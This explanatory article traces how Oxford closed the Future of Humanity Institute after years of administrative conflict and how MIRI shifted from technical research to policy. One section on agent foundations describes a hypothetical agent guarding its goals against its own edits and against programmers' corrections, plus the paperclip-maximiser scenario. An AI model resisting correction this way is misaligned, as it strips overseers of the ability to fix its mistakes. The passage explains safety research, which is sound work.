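# The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI's turn away from technical research

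## What were FHI and MIRI, and how was each organised?

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford where philosophers, mathematicians, computer scientists and others studied humanity's long-term prospects from 2005 to 2024. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that has focused since 2000 on machines more intelligent than people. Both treated advanced artificial intelligence as a possible cause of human extinction when most academics still regarded the idea as science fiction. Oxford closed FHI on 16 April 2024. The same year, MIRI announced that it now put policy and public communication before technical research, and then parted with its last large research team.

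### The Future of Humanity Institute

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, was a postdoctoral fellow at Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy (the Faculty) by 2003. He wanted to work on questions that no department covered. In 2005 James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who had begun writing about the future, gave Oxford what was then the largest gift in its history, and a small part of it funded Bostrom's project. According to the journalist Tom Ough (2025) in *The Misfit Prodigy*, this first grant was enough to pay a few people for three years. Bostrom hired three researchers.

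One of them was Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist who stayed to the end and wrote the institute's own history. According to Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, the institute hoped to find neglected subjects that deserved attention, show that progress on them was possible, and hand them on once other people had taken them up. By 2016 its website listed three conditions for choosing a question: it had to matter critically for humanity's future, other researchers had to be neglecting it unduly, and FHI had to have some idea of how to answer it. In its first years FHI worked largely on the ethics of human enhancement, such as drugs or implants that improve memory. It then turned to catastrophes and, from about 2011, to artificial intelligence.

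The idea most closely tied to FHI is existential risk, meaning a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its long-term potential. The second half of the definition takes in cases where people survive but can never recover, for instance after a collapse of civilisation that nothing can reverse. Bostrom had written about the concept before FHI existed, and the institute turned it into a field of study. One of its better-known results shows what the work looked like. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall asked how likely nature alone is to wipe out humanity in any given year. Humans have already lasted a couple of hundred thousand years, which they would hardly have done if the yearly chance from asteroids, volcanoes and the like were high. The fossil record therefore puts a ceiling on natural risk, and the three researchers argued that the risks people create for themselves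 stand well above it. (There is a catch, since only survivors are around to do the calculation. FHI researchers worked on that problem too, under the name "anthropic shadow".)

Two books brought this thinking to a wide readership. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) began as the AI chapter of a planned book on existential risk and grew into a book of its own. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) surveyed the full range of existential risks for general readers. By then FHI had about 40 staff, and Sandberg remembers research meetings with standing room only.

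### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI who was then 20, founded MIRI in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, under the name Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. They wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. MIRI (2024), in an update on its strategy, explained that the founders had assumed a mind of greater than human intelligence would also have greater than human morality.

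Yudkowsky came to think that it was false. He later saw intelligence as the ability to reach goals, which does not determine what goals a mind has. MIRI dates its change of direction to around 2003, but the change was less abrupt than that suggests. According to the Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the purpose on the group's tax forms from 2000 to 2006 was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI, and Yudkowsky published a long document called "Creating Friendly AI" in 2001. So the founders were thinking about the machine's character from early on, but they stopped believing that a good character would develop on its own.

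MIRI took its present name in January 2013. By then it had built a readership over some years, mainly through Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning and the forum LessWrong, which grew out of a blog that FHI had helped to start. The two institutes had many such ties. Bostrom and Yudkowsky knew each other from a 1990s mailing list for enthusiasts of radical technology, Yudkowsky wrote chapters for a 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited, and they later co-wrote a paper on the ethics of AI.

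### Alignment research and agent foundations

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Bostrom's best-known illustration of the difficulty is a machine told to raise a paperclip factory's output. If the machine can keep improving itself, and nobody has told it when to stop, it turns the Earth and then a growing part of space into paperclip factories. It does this because its makers gave it a goal that left out nearly everything they cared about, not because it bears anyone ill will.

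From 2013, MIRI approached the problem through what it called agent foundations, mathematical and conceptual research on what an intelligent agent is and how it reasons. MIRI thought engineers could hardly make a very capable agent safe while nobody could say, even in theory, how such an agent should think.

One question in this line of work is whether an agent that can rewrite its own program will keep its goals. Suppose an agent wants only paperclips and is offered a patch that would make it want staples instead. It judges the patch by how many paperclips it expects to result. It expects, say, a million if it keeps its current goal and roughly zero if it installs the patch, so it rejects the patch. The same argument applies to other goals, so it seems that a competent agent will keep its goals through any number of rewrites.

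But this only covers a patch whose effects the agent can foresee. An agent that wants to rewrite itself to become cleverer cannot work out beforehand everything its successor will do, or it would be that clever already. It has to trust the successor on general grounds, for instance by proving that whatever the successor concludes to be safe really is safe. However, a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that a consistent formal system strong enough to do ordinary arithmetic cannot prove that everything it proves is true. An agent that insists on proof can therefore vouch for a successor that reasons in a weaker system than its own, but not for one that reasons in the same system. It would have to become logically weaker with each rewrite or stop rewriting itself. A real agent would presumably do something more sensible, and researchers in agent foundations wanted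 to know what that was.

The same example raises a practical worry, because an agent that protects its goals from its own edits has just as much reason to protect them from its programmers' edits, including one that would correct a mistake. Nate Soares, who joined MIRI from Google and later ran it, took up that problem in a 2015 paper, "Corrigibility". According to MIRI's *Our Team* page, he was the primary author of most of the agent-foundations agenda, including the 2014 overview.

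### A guest of the Faculty

FHI had a director but no legal existence of its own. The legal person at Oxford is the university, formally the Chancellor, Masters and Scholars, which is the employer under the University of Oxford's code of practice for research staff. FHI could not employ anyone, own money or sign a contract in its own right. It did these things through the Faculty, which FHI's closing statement called its "organizational home".

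Philosophers from outside the institute therefore had a say in who joined it. Faculty staff interviewed Sandberg in 2005, and outside members of the Faculty also sat on later appointment panels. Sandberg recalls that some candidates had to show work that made sense to those panels, regardless of what FHI wanted them to do. He adds that senior people whose discipline belonged to another faculty were nearly impossible to appoint, an awkward restriction for an institute that prided itself on mixing disciplines. Salaries had to fit the university's scales even when a donor was willing to pay more.

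Similarly, a donor who wanted to give FHI a grant gave the money to the university for FHI's use. Practice varies across Oxford, but other departments show the general pattern. In psychology, the department agrees the budget and a central office must then approve every application, according to the University of Oxford's *Research Funding Information*. Medical researchers may also need permission from the head of their department or division, according to separate University of Oxford guidance. By Sandberg's account, after both the funder and the university had approved a grant to FHI, the Faculty still had to release the money into FHI's account before anyone could spend it.

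FHI's researchers worked on fixed-term contracts. The UK government's guidance *Fixed-term employment contracts* defines these as contracts that end on a particular date or on completion of a specific task. A contract with an agreed end date normally ends automatically on that date, without notice from the employer, though employees with at least two years' continuous service have the same redundancy rights as permanent staff.

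Fixed-term contracts were common across Oxford, not just at FHI. Oxford departments treat outside grant funding as a good reason to make a job fixed-term, because the funding is temporary too. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2024) cites a union report in which two thirds of Oxford's academic staff were on fixed-term contracts, compared with an average of 40% at large universities in the Russell Group, a group of research-intensive British universities. Sandberg writes that dismissing people is "basically impossible" at Oxford, so contracts of two or three years also let FHI take a chance on unusual candidates and part with those who did not fit. He guesses that about 30% of those it hired got an extension.

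The arrangement was convenient only as long as FHI could renew the contracts of the people it wanted to keep, and the Faculty controlled renewals. If the Faculty no longer wanted to host the institute, it could withhold its consent and let the contracts expire, without dismissing anyone or judging the research.

### A nonprofit with its own board

MIRI employs its own staff, raises and holds its own money, and answers to its own board of directors. Because it has no host institution, it could create a post or accept a donation without asking a university. But it also had no university's name or permanent income to rely on, and nobody else was committed to paying its staff if donations stopped.

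MIRI's *Team* lists five directors in 2026: Yudkowsky, Soares, Blake Borgeson, Anna Salamon and Edwin Evans, who years earlier had helped to match other people's donations to the institute. Malo Bourgon, the chief executive since 2023, is not on the board. When MIRI announced his appointment that October, it also made Yudkowsky chair of the board, explaining that his views already carried great weight in its strategy. According to the same announcement, Yudkowsky, Soares and Bourgon favoured different kinds of technical research, so the board gave each of them a separate budget to fund work he thought promising.

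Two or three people set MIRI's direction, and no outside body had the standing to overrule them. A research programme there was more likely to end because they stopped believing in it than because they lost the means to continue. FHI's leaders, by contrast, could lose the means to do their research at Oxford while still believing in it.

MIRI does have to satisfy the US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Since 2001 it has been a 501(c)(3) organisation, named after the section of the tax code that exempts charitable, educational and scientific bodies from income tax and lets donors deduct what they give. The status comes with limits on politics. Political Law Briefing (2026) describes the stricter one, a complete ban on political activity, which in practice means supporting or opposing candidates for office. A group that breaks the ban can lose its exemption.

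The rule on lobbying (attempting to influence legislation) is looser. A 501(c)(3) organisation may lobby as long as lobbying is not a substantial part of its activities. By default the IRS decides what is substantial case by case, looking at the money spent and the hours that staff and volunteers put in, and an organisation can lose its exemption after one year of excess. Many prefer a fixed limit, and they can choose to have the IRS judge them on spending alone, under a sliding scale in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*. An organisation that spends $6 million a year on its charitable purposes could spend $450,000 of it on lobbying, which is $225,000 for the first $1.5 million plus 5% of the remaining $4.5 million. If it spent $550,000 instead, it would owe a 25% tax on the extra $100,000, and it would risk its exemption only if its lobbying was excessive over a four-year period. The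 limit cannot exceed $1 million, however large the organisation's budget.

Education about public policy falls outside these limits. The B. H. Roberts Foundation's *The IRS describes the intersection of exempt nonprofit status and lobbying* reproduces IRS wording that allows charities to hold educational meetings and hand out educational material on policy questions without this counting as lobbying. MIRI can therefore publish as much as it likes on why it expects advanced AI to kill everyone, but pressing legislators to pass a particular bill counts as lobbying. By 2024 MIRI wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In its strategy update that year, it acknowledged that its tax status somewhat limited its policy work, and said that it worked closely with groups whose legal form left them freer to campaign.

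## How did Oxford come to close FHI?

For 15 years the Faculty's control over posts and grants was mostly a nuisance to FHI. In 2020 the Faculty began using it to stop the institute from hiring and raising money. FHI then shrank as its contracts ran out, and Oxford closed what remained in April 2024.

Oxford has confirmed the closure but has not explained how it reached the decision, and the Faculty has never published a detailed account. The dates of the main steps come from FHI's closing statement and Sandberg's report, both written by people who had just lost their institute. Most of the detail in between comes from former staff who spoke to Ough for *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024) and the book that followed. Chris Timpson, who became chair of the Faculty in 2018, declined to comment when Ough asked for an interview.

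### A freeze on hiring and fundraising

According to the closing statement, the Faculty froze FHI's fundraising and hiring from 2020. Ough dates the hiring freeze to late 2020 and attributes it to the university, while FHI's own documents attribute it to the Faculty. Nobody has published the order, so it is unclear who signed it, what reasons it gave, or what FHI could have done to end the freeze. The main effect was that FHI could not appoint new staff or take new research scholars, the young researchers it had been bringing in for two-year terms since 2018.

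The freeze came as a shock, although some people at FHI had anticipated one. In 2019 they listed things that might destroy the institute in a shared document and voted on the entries. A participant told Ough that many entries were about administrative trouble, and that some specifically mentioned a hiring freeze. Another popular entry was that too much of FHI's research stayed in private documents and had no wider effect, which the participant thought had also happened to the list.

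The Faculty did occasionally let FHI hire, after negotiation. There is no public record of how many exceptions it made, or for whom. They were too few to replace the people who left, and an institute that has to negotiate for each post can hardly plan a recruitment round.

A hiring freeze shrinks an institute much faster when most of its staff have fixed-term contracts than when they are permanent and leave only by retiring or resigning. Suppose an institute has 40 people on contracts that last two and a half years on average, so about 16 contracts end each year. If 30% of those people get an extension, which was Sandberg's guess for FHI, about 11 leave. Normally the institute would hire 11 replacements. If it cannot hire, it has 29 people after one year, 21 after two and 15 after three.

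FHI's actual staff numbers will not have followed this curve exactly, because Sandberg, Ord and a few other senior researchers stayed to the end. The Faculty must have kept renewing some contracts or given some people long ones. But FHI still shrank. The last scholars to arrive before the freeze had finished their two years by 2022, and by June of that year, according to Ough, FHI was back to the number of staff it had in 2017. In a personal post, *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), Sandberg wrote that the short contracts "really bit us once we could not hire".

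The fundraising freeze made it harder to keep existing staff, since extending a grant-funded post takes money as well as the Faculty's consent. But the hiring ban probably did more damage, since the institute still had grant money it could not spend.

The Faculty could cause all this by continuing to refuse new appointments, without deciding to close FHI. It could still regard the matter as open and tell others so, and FHI had no definite decision to appeal against. Meanwhile, FHI's researchers kept working, and the institute looked busy from outside. Sandberg's list of work from the years of the freeze includes a 2021 report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks, advice to the office of the UN Secretary-General, and a new programme on whether AI systems could be sentient.

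Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed that the freeze and related measures were meant to stifle FHI's work. Their accounts are better evidence of how staff experienced the measures than of what the Faculty intended, because none of them took part in the Faculty's decisions and no minutes or letters from its side are public. Bostrom said he wished he had "pulled the plug" himself in 2019 or 2020, when new rules and procedures were accumulating.

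### Trajan House

During the pandemic, FHI moved out of Littlegate House, in the centre of Oxford, where it had worked since its first years. For a long time its offices there were next to the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, an Oxford group that Sandberg describes as a natural ally. By May 2021 FHI was in Trajan House, a former school building on Mill Street, which it shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Global Priorities Institute (another young research group in the Faculty) and several nonprofits with similar aims.

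FHI had intellectual interests in common with its neighbours. Effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, had come to treat existential risk as a leading cause, and Ord was one of its founders. The building's lunch room was meant to make people from the different organisations mix. But FHI had moved away from an Oxford ally and in with a movement. According to a former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, the university and the Faculty had rarely shown much interest in that movement. Ough thinks the move may not have helped relations with the university. There is no sign that it caused the freeze, which was already in force.

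FHI was still part of Oxford and subject to its rules after it moved to Trajan House, a building full of independent charities. In one trivial example, Sandberg records that FHI's members could not use the building's nap room because of regulations that applied to university employees. People at the nonprofits could use it.

The new offices were not much larger than the old ones, and boxes sat unopened for months. Senior researchers came in less often than before. The new offices had nothing like the big whiteboard room at Littlegate House, where people had casually joined each other's arguments.

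### Losing the website and the administrators

In 2022 FHI lost the ability to update its website. Sandberg mentions this only in an appendix on how the institute described its goals over the years, to explain why the 2020 wording was the last. He does not say who removed the access or whether it was deliberate. The site still described FHI as a "unique world-leading research center" while its staff were leaving. Its members announced the closure in 2024 on a website outside the university's domain.

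The loss of administrators did more harm. FHI depended on its own operations staff to get appointments, contracts and payments through the Faculty. Bostrom and Ough both say that Tanya Singh, who had held several senior operations posts since 2017, at times worked up to 22 hours a day. She left in June 2022. FHI could not advertise her job because the freeze covered administrators as well as researchers. The Faculty seconded a part-time administrator, who covered a fraction of her hours.

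This made the decline self-reinforcing. An institute with fewer administrators is slower to prepare the paperwork for an exception or a renewal, and more likely to make mistakes that annoy a university. Seminars and informal evenings dwindled. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who had joined in 2019, told Ough that it felt as if FHI "was dying a slow death".

For a few months that year, new money seemed to be on the way. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire, was planning to give heavily to work on the long-term future, and people from Trajan House, including FHI staff, travelled to the Bahamas to see him. His business collapsed in a huge fraud before the end of the year. His money probably could not have saved FHI at Oxford while the Faculty barred the institute from raising funds or hiring. The collapse embarrassed effective altruism and everyone close to it, shortly before FHI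 had its own scandal.

### The 1996 email

On 9 January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for an email he had sent in 1996, when he was 23, to the mailing list through which he knew Yudkowsky. In a discussion of offensive ways of speaking, he had written the sentence "Blacks are more stupid than whites" and said that he liked it and thought it was true. He added that he did not dislike black people, but he predicted that most readers would take the sentence as an expression of hatred, and he used a racial slur to spell out what they would hear.

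Bostrom wrote in the *Apology for an Old Email* that he had heard somebody was searching the list's archive for embarrassing material, and that he wanted to act first. Ough identifies the searcher as Émile P. Torres, a former supporter of longtermism (the view that protecting the long-run future is the key moral priority of our time) who had become one of its fiercest critics. Bostrom does not use Twitter, so Sandberg linked to the apology there for him. *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, dates this to 11 January, but Ough gives the date as 9 January.

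In the apology, Bostrom called the email disgusting, said it did not represent his views "then or now", and said he had apologised to the list within 24 hours of sending it. He attributed disparities in cognitive capacity at least partly to unequal access to education, nutrition and health care. He asked whether genes also contributed to differences between groups, but said this was not his area of expertise and left the question to others. He rejected eugenics "as the term is commonly understood", but defended wide parental choice over genetic screening and some forms of enhancement.

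These passages did little to help Bostrom. Torres and other critics cited both the email and the apology as evidence that eugenics lay behind longtermism. Some FHI staff also disapproved, and one former member told Ough that the apology was "insensitive". The Oxford Blue pointed out in *Investigation launched into Oxford don's racist email* that Bostrom had reproduced the slur uncensored.

The university responded quickly. In a statement to The Daily Beast, which The College Fix reproduced, a representative said that the university and the Faculty were investigating the matter and that the university condemned "in the strongest terms possible" the views Bostrom had expressed. By then, the Faculty had been restricting hiring at Bostrom's institute for more than two years.

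### An institute without a director

The university suspended Bostrom during the investigation. According to Ough, he could not contact his colleagues or do anything connected with FHI. Investigations often include such a ban to keep the person being investigated from influencing witnesses. At FHI, the ban also removed the only person with whom the university would discuss the institute.

Bostrom's staff wanted to know what would happen to them. The university refused to discuss it with them, saying that FHI's future was a matter for its director. But Bostrom, the director, was not allowed to talk to them either. A former colleague told Ough that Bostrom was "an extreme stickler for rules", which suggests that he did not keep in touch with them informally.

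FHI had no board that could appoint a temporary replacement, and only Bostrom spoke for it. During his suspension the freeze stayed in place and contracts kept running down, but nobody had a director's authority to press for exceptions or negotiate a way out of the Faculty. Nothing published suggests that the university suspended Bostrom to produce this result. Naming an acting director could have avoided it, and only Oxford can explain why it didn't name one.

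On 10 August 2023, seven months after the apology, the investigation ended in Bostrom's favour, and he was able to return to his duties. He has since added an extract from the outcome to the apology. According to the extract, the investigators did not consider him a racist or think that he held racist views, and they accepted that the apology was sincere. They were also encouraged that he had begun a process of reflection and "self-education". Bostrom chose the extract himself and it has a gap, so it does not show whether the full decision contained any criticism.

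### The attempts to save FHI

FHI was already looking for a way out of its situation before the email affair. At one point it asked Open Philanthropy, its biggest donor, to suggest to Oxford's vice-chancellor that the institute should have more autonomy. Staff told Ough that this was badly received. There was also a review of FHI's position in the university and its options, but the conclusions are not public. A person consulted for the review said in a forum discussion, *FHI has shut down yesterday*, that it took place before the controversy over Bostrom.

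Senior staff considered at least four larger changes. Ough lists them without dates and says little about how far each one got.

One proposal was for Bostrom to stay on as director of research and hand the management to a chief executive. This would have addressed a complaint from inside FHI. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had built up the research scholars' programme, had criticised Bostrom's management when resigning in 2021. Nobody has said publicly why the change did not happen. Hiring a chief executive from outside would have required an exception to the hiring freeze. The Faculty would also have kept control of contracts and grants, so the plan could have worked only if better management had persuaded the Faculty to relent.

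Another idea was for FHI to join one of Oxford's colleges, which are self-governing and have their own money and staff. This could have given FHI a place at Oxford outside the Faculty. It is unclear whether any college made an offer or even received a formal request. A college would have had to take on an institute with a large administrative load and, after January 2023, a notorious director.

FHI could also have left the university, as its largest team, the Centre for the Governance of AI, did in 2021. The stated reason it did not is that staff valued their connection with Oxford. This is understandable, since they had spent years getting academics to take strange-sounding ideas seriously, and Oxford's name helped. Leaving would also have been complicated, because the university legally employed the staff and held the grants. As it turned out, the Faculty was about to end the connection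 anyway.

The last plan was to transfer FHI to the Faculty of Physics, which would have kept the institute at Oxford and its staff employed by the university, but ended the Faculty of Philosophy's involvement. The plan got as far as discussions. FHI staff suspected that the Faculty of Philosophy had sabotaged the transfer, but Ough reports no evidence for this, and nobody from Physics has given a public account. Physics could have had its own reasons to hesitate, including the cost of running the institute and the publicity around Bostrom.

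In 2026 Sandberg was research lead of Technology, Computation and Superintelligence, an Oxford programme of small-group discussions under the physicist Shivaji Sondhi. Ord was an affiliate, and Bostrom spoke there on 13 May. So some physicists at Oxford were interested in these people and their subject. But a discussion series is a much smaller undertaking than an institute with a payroll, and we can learn little from it about who stopped the transfer.

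### The decision not to renew

In late 2023, a few months after Bostrom's return, the Faculty decided not to renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff. Both the closing statement and Sandberg's report include this decision, but neither gives an exact date or the Faculty's reasons. Researchers could no longer hope for another contract when theirs ran out, and FHI could not replace those who left.

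At this point Oxford could have just waited for the last contracts to lapse. Bostrom told Ough he had expected the Faculty to "let us bleed out", and that the formal closure was a relief. The institute ceased to exist on 16 April 2024. Ord put the closing statement online, which referred to "increasing administrative headwinds" within the Faculty.

Oxford's announcement was brief. In Cherwell's *Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University*, a spokesperson said the university had taken "the difficult decision" to close FHI and thanked its researchers for an important contribution to the study of humanity's future. The philosophy blog Daily Nous obtained a slightly longer version, which readers copied into a LessWrong discussion, *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*. The longer version added that researchers elsewhere at Oxford would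 probably continue to work on the subject.

When Ough later sent the university a detailed list of questions, it replied with a general statement that it regularly considers the best structures for its research and that, after such consideration, "the decision was made" to close the institute. Ough describes this as the statement the university released at the time of the closure, but the wording is different. The earlier version called the decision difficult, while the later one presents it as the result of a routine review. Neither version mentions the freeze, the contracts, the email or any fault in FHI's work. Ough's book, published in 2025, includes the same reply and nothing further from Oxford. By December 2026, neither the university nor the Faculty had published a fuller account.

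Ough reports that, by Bostrom's account, the university did give him a reason, which was that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. Bostrom says he asked whether the email had anything to do with the decision, and the university said it had not. Oxford has not contradicted his account.

The freeze began more than two years before the email came to light, so the email cannot have started the decline. The commenter in *FHI has shut down yesterday* who had been consulted on the institute's future remembered its relations with the university as already "highly dysfunctional" by then. It is harder to judge how the email affected FHI's chances in 2023. It left the institute without its director for months, and can hardly have encouraged a college or another faculty to take FHI in, even if the people who made the final decision never discussed the email.

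FHI's own records give some support to the university's explanation about bandwidth. Sandberg blames the "limited faculty administrative capacity for hiring", and the freezes that followed, for the institute's failure to spend much of its largest grant. FHI had grown larger than the Faculty that housed it, and a philosophy department is not set up to run an organisation of that size. But limited capacity explains the 2020 freeze better than the 2024 closure, by which time much less of FHI was left to manage. Ough notes that within four months of closing FHI, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same Faculty, with an entirely new staff and a promise of "big-picture thinking" about the future of AI.

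## Why did FHI and the Faculty fall out?

In 2018 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave FHI £13.3 million, which Sandberg says was then the largest donation in the Faculty's history. Two years later the Faculty stopped the institute from raising money. Oxford's remark about "operational bandwidth" only partly explains this, and the people who worked at FHI disagree about the other reasons. Some say the Faculty obstructed them. Others think FHI was difficult for the Faculty to work with, or that Bostrom ran it badly.

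### Obstruction by the Faculty

Carrick Flynn, a Yale Law School graduate who had first come to FHI as a volunteer, needed 308 emails to get a small grant into the institute's account, even though the funder and the university had already approved it. This became a favourite FHI story about the Faculty. One of FHI's administrators jokingly defined a unit called "the Oxford", equal to the work of reading and writing 308 emails. At five minutes an email, that is nearly 26 hours, or more than three working days. In a forum discussion of Sandberg's report, Flynn confirmed the figure and wrote that "FHI died because Oxford killed it."

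The story is good evidence that the Faculty could be very slow to release money, but little evidence of its motive. Neither Flynn nor Sandberg gives a date or explains what the emails were about, and an overloaded office could generate as many emails as a hostile one.

Delays could do more harm than wasting administrators' time. Jan Kulveit's *What we tried* (2022) describes a forecasting service he set up early in the COVID-19 pandemic with other FHI researchers and friends from the Czech effective altruism community. Official counts missed most infections, so the team asked skilled forecasters to estimate the true numbers for a few countries, extended these estimates to other countries with simple models, and fed the results into a large epidemic model. Visitors to the website could choose a weaker or stronger government response and see how the epidemic would probably develop. The site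 reached 10,000 users a day, and the team advised several regional governments in Pakistan.

By June 2020 Kulveit wanted to expand the project and warn countries of second waves about three months ahead. A large funder offered $100,000, but the expansion never happened. Kulveit and Gavin Leech (2022) write in *How we failed* that Oxford could not accept the money in a way that let the team hire forecasters in time. Ough adds that some of the money would have paid for outside software engineers, which also made the grant awkward for the university.

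Oxford is the only obstacle in Ough's version of this story, but Kulveit and Leech mention two more. The team tried to take the money through a charity, but the funder could only give to charities it had vetted, and vetting one would have taken too long and cost too much for a grant of that size. No effective altruist donor would step in either. Kulveit did not accuse anyone at Oxford of ill will. He told Ough that crises and academic grant processing move on different timescales, and that he came to worry about the same problem with other risks FHI studied. None of the three blames the Faculty in particular.

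Several former staff blamed the Faculty, and told Ough that relations got worse after Chris Timpson became its chair in 2018. Bostrom would not comment on individuals, but said that the new rules of 2019 and 2020 were there "to throw sand into the gears". He had been more cheerful about Oxford in a 2018 poem, where he complained of "thousand meetings, thousand emails, thousand rules" but also wrote that the university's inefficiency left hiding places where odd ideas could grow, and asked why FHI should not be based there. Sandberg writes that the Centre for the Governance of AI left in 2021 to escape restrictions that the Faculty's administration had imposed.

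So something probably did change around 2018, but it is harder to attribute the change to the new chair. That was also the year of the £13.3 million grant, and the year FHI launched its programme for research scholars and began paying for doctoral students from nearly every part of the university. Any chair would have faced a sudden rise in the number of appointments and payments that FHI wanted the Faculty to handle. Because the new chair and the extra work arrived together, FHI's staff cannot easily separate their effects from memory.

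### A difficult tenant

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh helped run FHI for four years from 2011 and then became the first executive director of a similar centre at Cambridge. When FHI closed, he objected that people were telling only one side of the story. He wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative", mostly over administrative matters that had little or nothing to do with its research.

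Ó hÉigeartaigh gave an example from his first months. FHI's staff regarded the Faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant who thwarted everything they wanted to do. Ó hÉigeartaigh went to see him, and the two began meeting monthly to go through FHI's plans. Nearly all of them turned out to be possible. Sometimes FHI had to follow a procedure it had been ignoring, or tell somebody who needed to know, and its failure to do so had been causing the administrator a great deal of extra work. After that, the administrator regularly worked overtime to help FHI meet deadlines. One Easter Monday he helped sort out a visa problem for a researcher's wife who was stuck at an airport.

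This story reflects rather well on Ó hÉigeartaigh, which is a reason for some caution. But Flynn, who had to do similar work, credited him with helping to keep FHI alive, even though the two men divide the blame differently. The story also shows serious friction by 2011, seven years before Timpson became chair. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought it could still have been repaired then, but he suspected that by FHI's later years both sides were too entrenched for monthly meetings to help.

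The offences that Ough lists were each too small to close an institute over. Administrators criticised FHI's staff for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, so the Faculty had to pay the monthly charges. FHI did not care about these matters, but they used up the Faculty's goodwill, which it needed for every appointment and grant.

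Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, defended Bostrom's stubbornness. He argued that other institutes in FHI's position had given in to outside pressure and stopped producing interesting ideas, while FHI had kept its independence for longer than any other he could think of. If he is right, FHI could not have done its research without some of these quarrels. Ó hÉigeartaigh agreed that Bostrom had been right to protect FHI's intellectual independence, and that doing so had sometimes seriously harmed the institute. But he thought this was mostly separate from following the university's procedures. In his view, people who are going to be weird in one respect should try to be easy to deal with in others. Habryka became more sympathetic to this view after speaking privately to other people who had been at FHI.

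FHI asked Open Philanthropy, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy for the institute. Oxford took this badly, and it probably did not help FHI's relations with the Faculty. Open Philanthropy had some reason to be interested in how Oxford treated FHI, since so much of its money lay unspent. But the request bypassed the Faculty, which was risky because FHI would still depend on the Faculty if the request failed. Ough does not say when this happened, so it could have contributed to the freeze or been a response to it.

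### Bostrom as a manager

Ó hÉigeartaigh thought that the largest single cause of FHI's end was probably "garden variety incompetence" in Bostrom's handling of the Faculty. (He later explained that he had taken the phrase from a commenter who had asked whether it applied to Oxford.)

Bostrom wanted FHI's researchers to have as few distractions as possible. They did not have to teach, and over time they felt less pressure to publish in academic journals. He protected his own concentration just as carefully. He usually arrived at the office in the afternoon and worked into the small hours, and he spent half of each year with his family in Montreal. Tanya Singh, who was at times his assistant, knocked on his door only seven or eight times in five years. By all accounts he spent little time on relations with the Faculty. His administrators, who lacked a professor's standing, had to manage those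 relations.

Owen Cotton-Barratt addressed his resignation letter of August 2021 to Bostrom, but also sent it to FHI's staff and some of its allies. Ough, who has read the letter, describes it as gentle in tone but serious in substance. Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership, but wrote that Bostrom was bad at delegating and reluctant to put effort into communicating with staff. He also wrote that FHI had suffered because Bostrom put his own research before the institute's relationship with the university.

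Someone other than Cotton-Barratt passed the letter on to the Faculty, to the dismay of FHI's staff. The Faculty now had a written statement from one of FHI's senior people that the institute's director neglected the university. Bostrom called the letter well-meaning but "a bit of a facepalm", and put it down to a culture of extreme openness among effective altruists. He said it "set us back administratively by about a year".

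In the remarks Ough quotes, Bostrom describes the damage the letter did but does not say whether Cotton-Barratt was right. His estimate of a year's delay suggests that in mid-2021 FHI was still making some progress with the Faculty, or thought it was. The letter cannot have caused the freeze, which was already in force. But the habits it described were older than the freeze, and the Faculty could have noticed without the letter that FHI's director rarely spoke to it. Cotton-Barratt told Ough in 2024 that he had hoped to help FHI become the best version of itself and thought Bostrom had done a great job of building it.

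Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, was harsher. She told Ough that Bostrom had led autocratically and overridden signs that things were going wrong. She thought his stubbornness was useful in a philosopher, but not in the head of an institute in a "deeply political" position. Cremer is not a neutral witness, since she also considers much of FHI's research poor, but two people who admired it agree with her on this point.

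In a section of his final report called "Where we failed", Sandberg criticizes FHI without singling out Bostrom. He writes that FHI did not put enough effort into university politics and social ties to build a stable relationship with the Faculty. He also admits to "serious missteps" in what FHI told other parts of the university, because it misunderstood how they would take the message. He recommends finding friendly insiders who can translate between the two cultures, roughly what Ó hÉigeartaigh had done ten years earlier. Sandberg also thinks FHI kept its informal ways for too long. They had suited a director and three researchers, but an institute of 40 people needed more structure. He says FHI "somewhat failed" to introduce it without creating either bureaucracy or a lack of delegation.

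These admissions carry some weight because Sandberg loved the institute and was writing its final report. He gives no examples of the missteps, but the appeal to the vice-chancellor may have been one.

### Two ideas of good work

Even a well-managed FHI would have been an odd fit for a philosophy faculty. Niel Bowerman, its assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the Faculty valued widely cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world".

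The difference mattered less when FHI was poor. In its early years the institute had to apply for ordinary academic grants, and members felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise. FHI counted 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, when it had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Some of this work had little to do with what they cared about most. One grant paid for research on the ethics of cognitive enhancement, and an insurance company later paid FHI to study the risks of insurers all using the same catastrophe models.

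*Superintelligence* then came out, and FHI gained donors who shared its goals and attached few conditions. Open Philanthropy's £13.3 million was about three times the total FHI had received from its main funding sources up to 2016. FHI's researchers could now work on whatever they thought mattered most and had less reason to produce the kind of work the Faculty valued.

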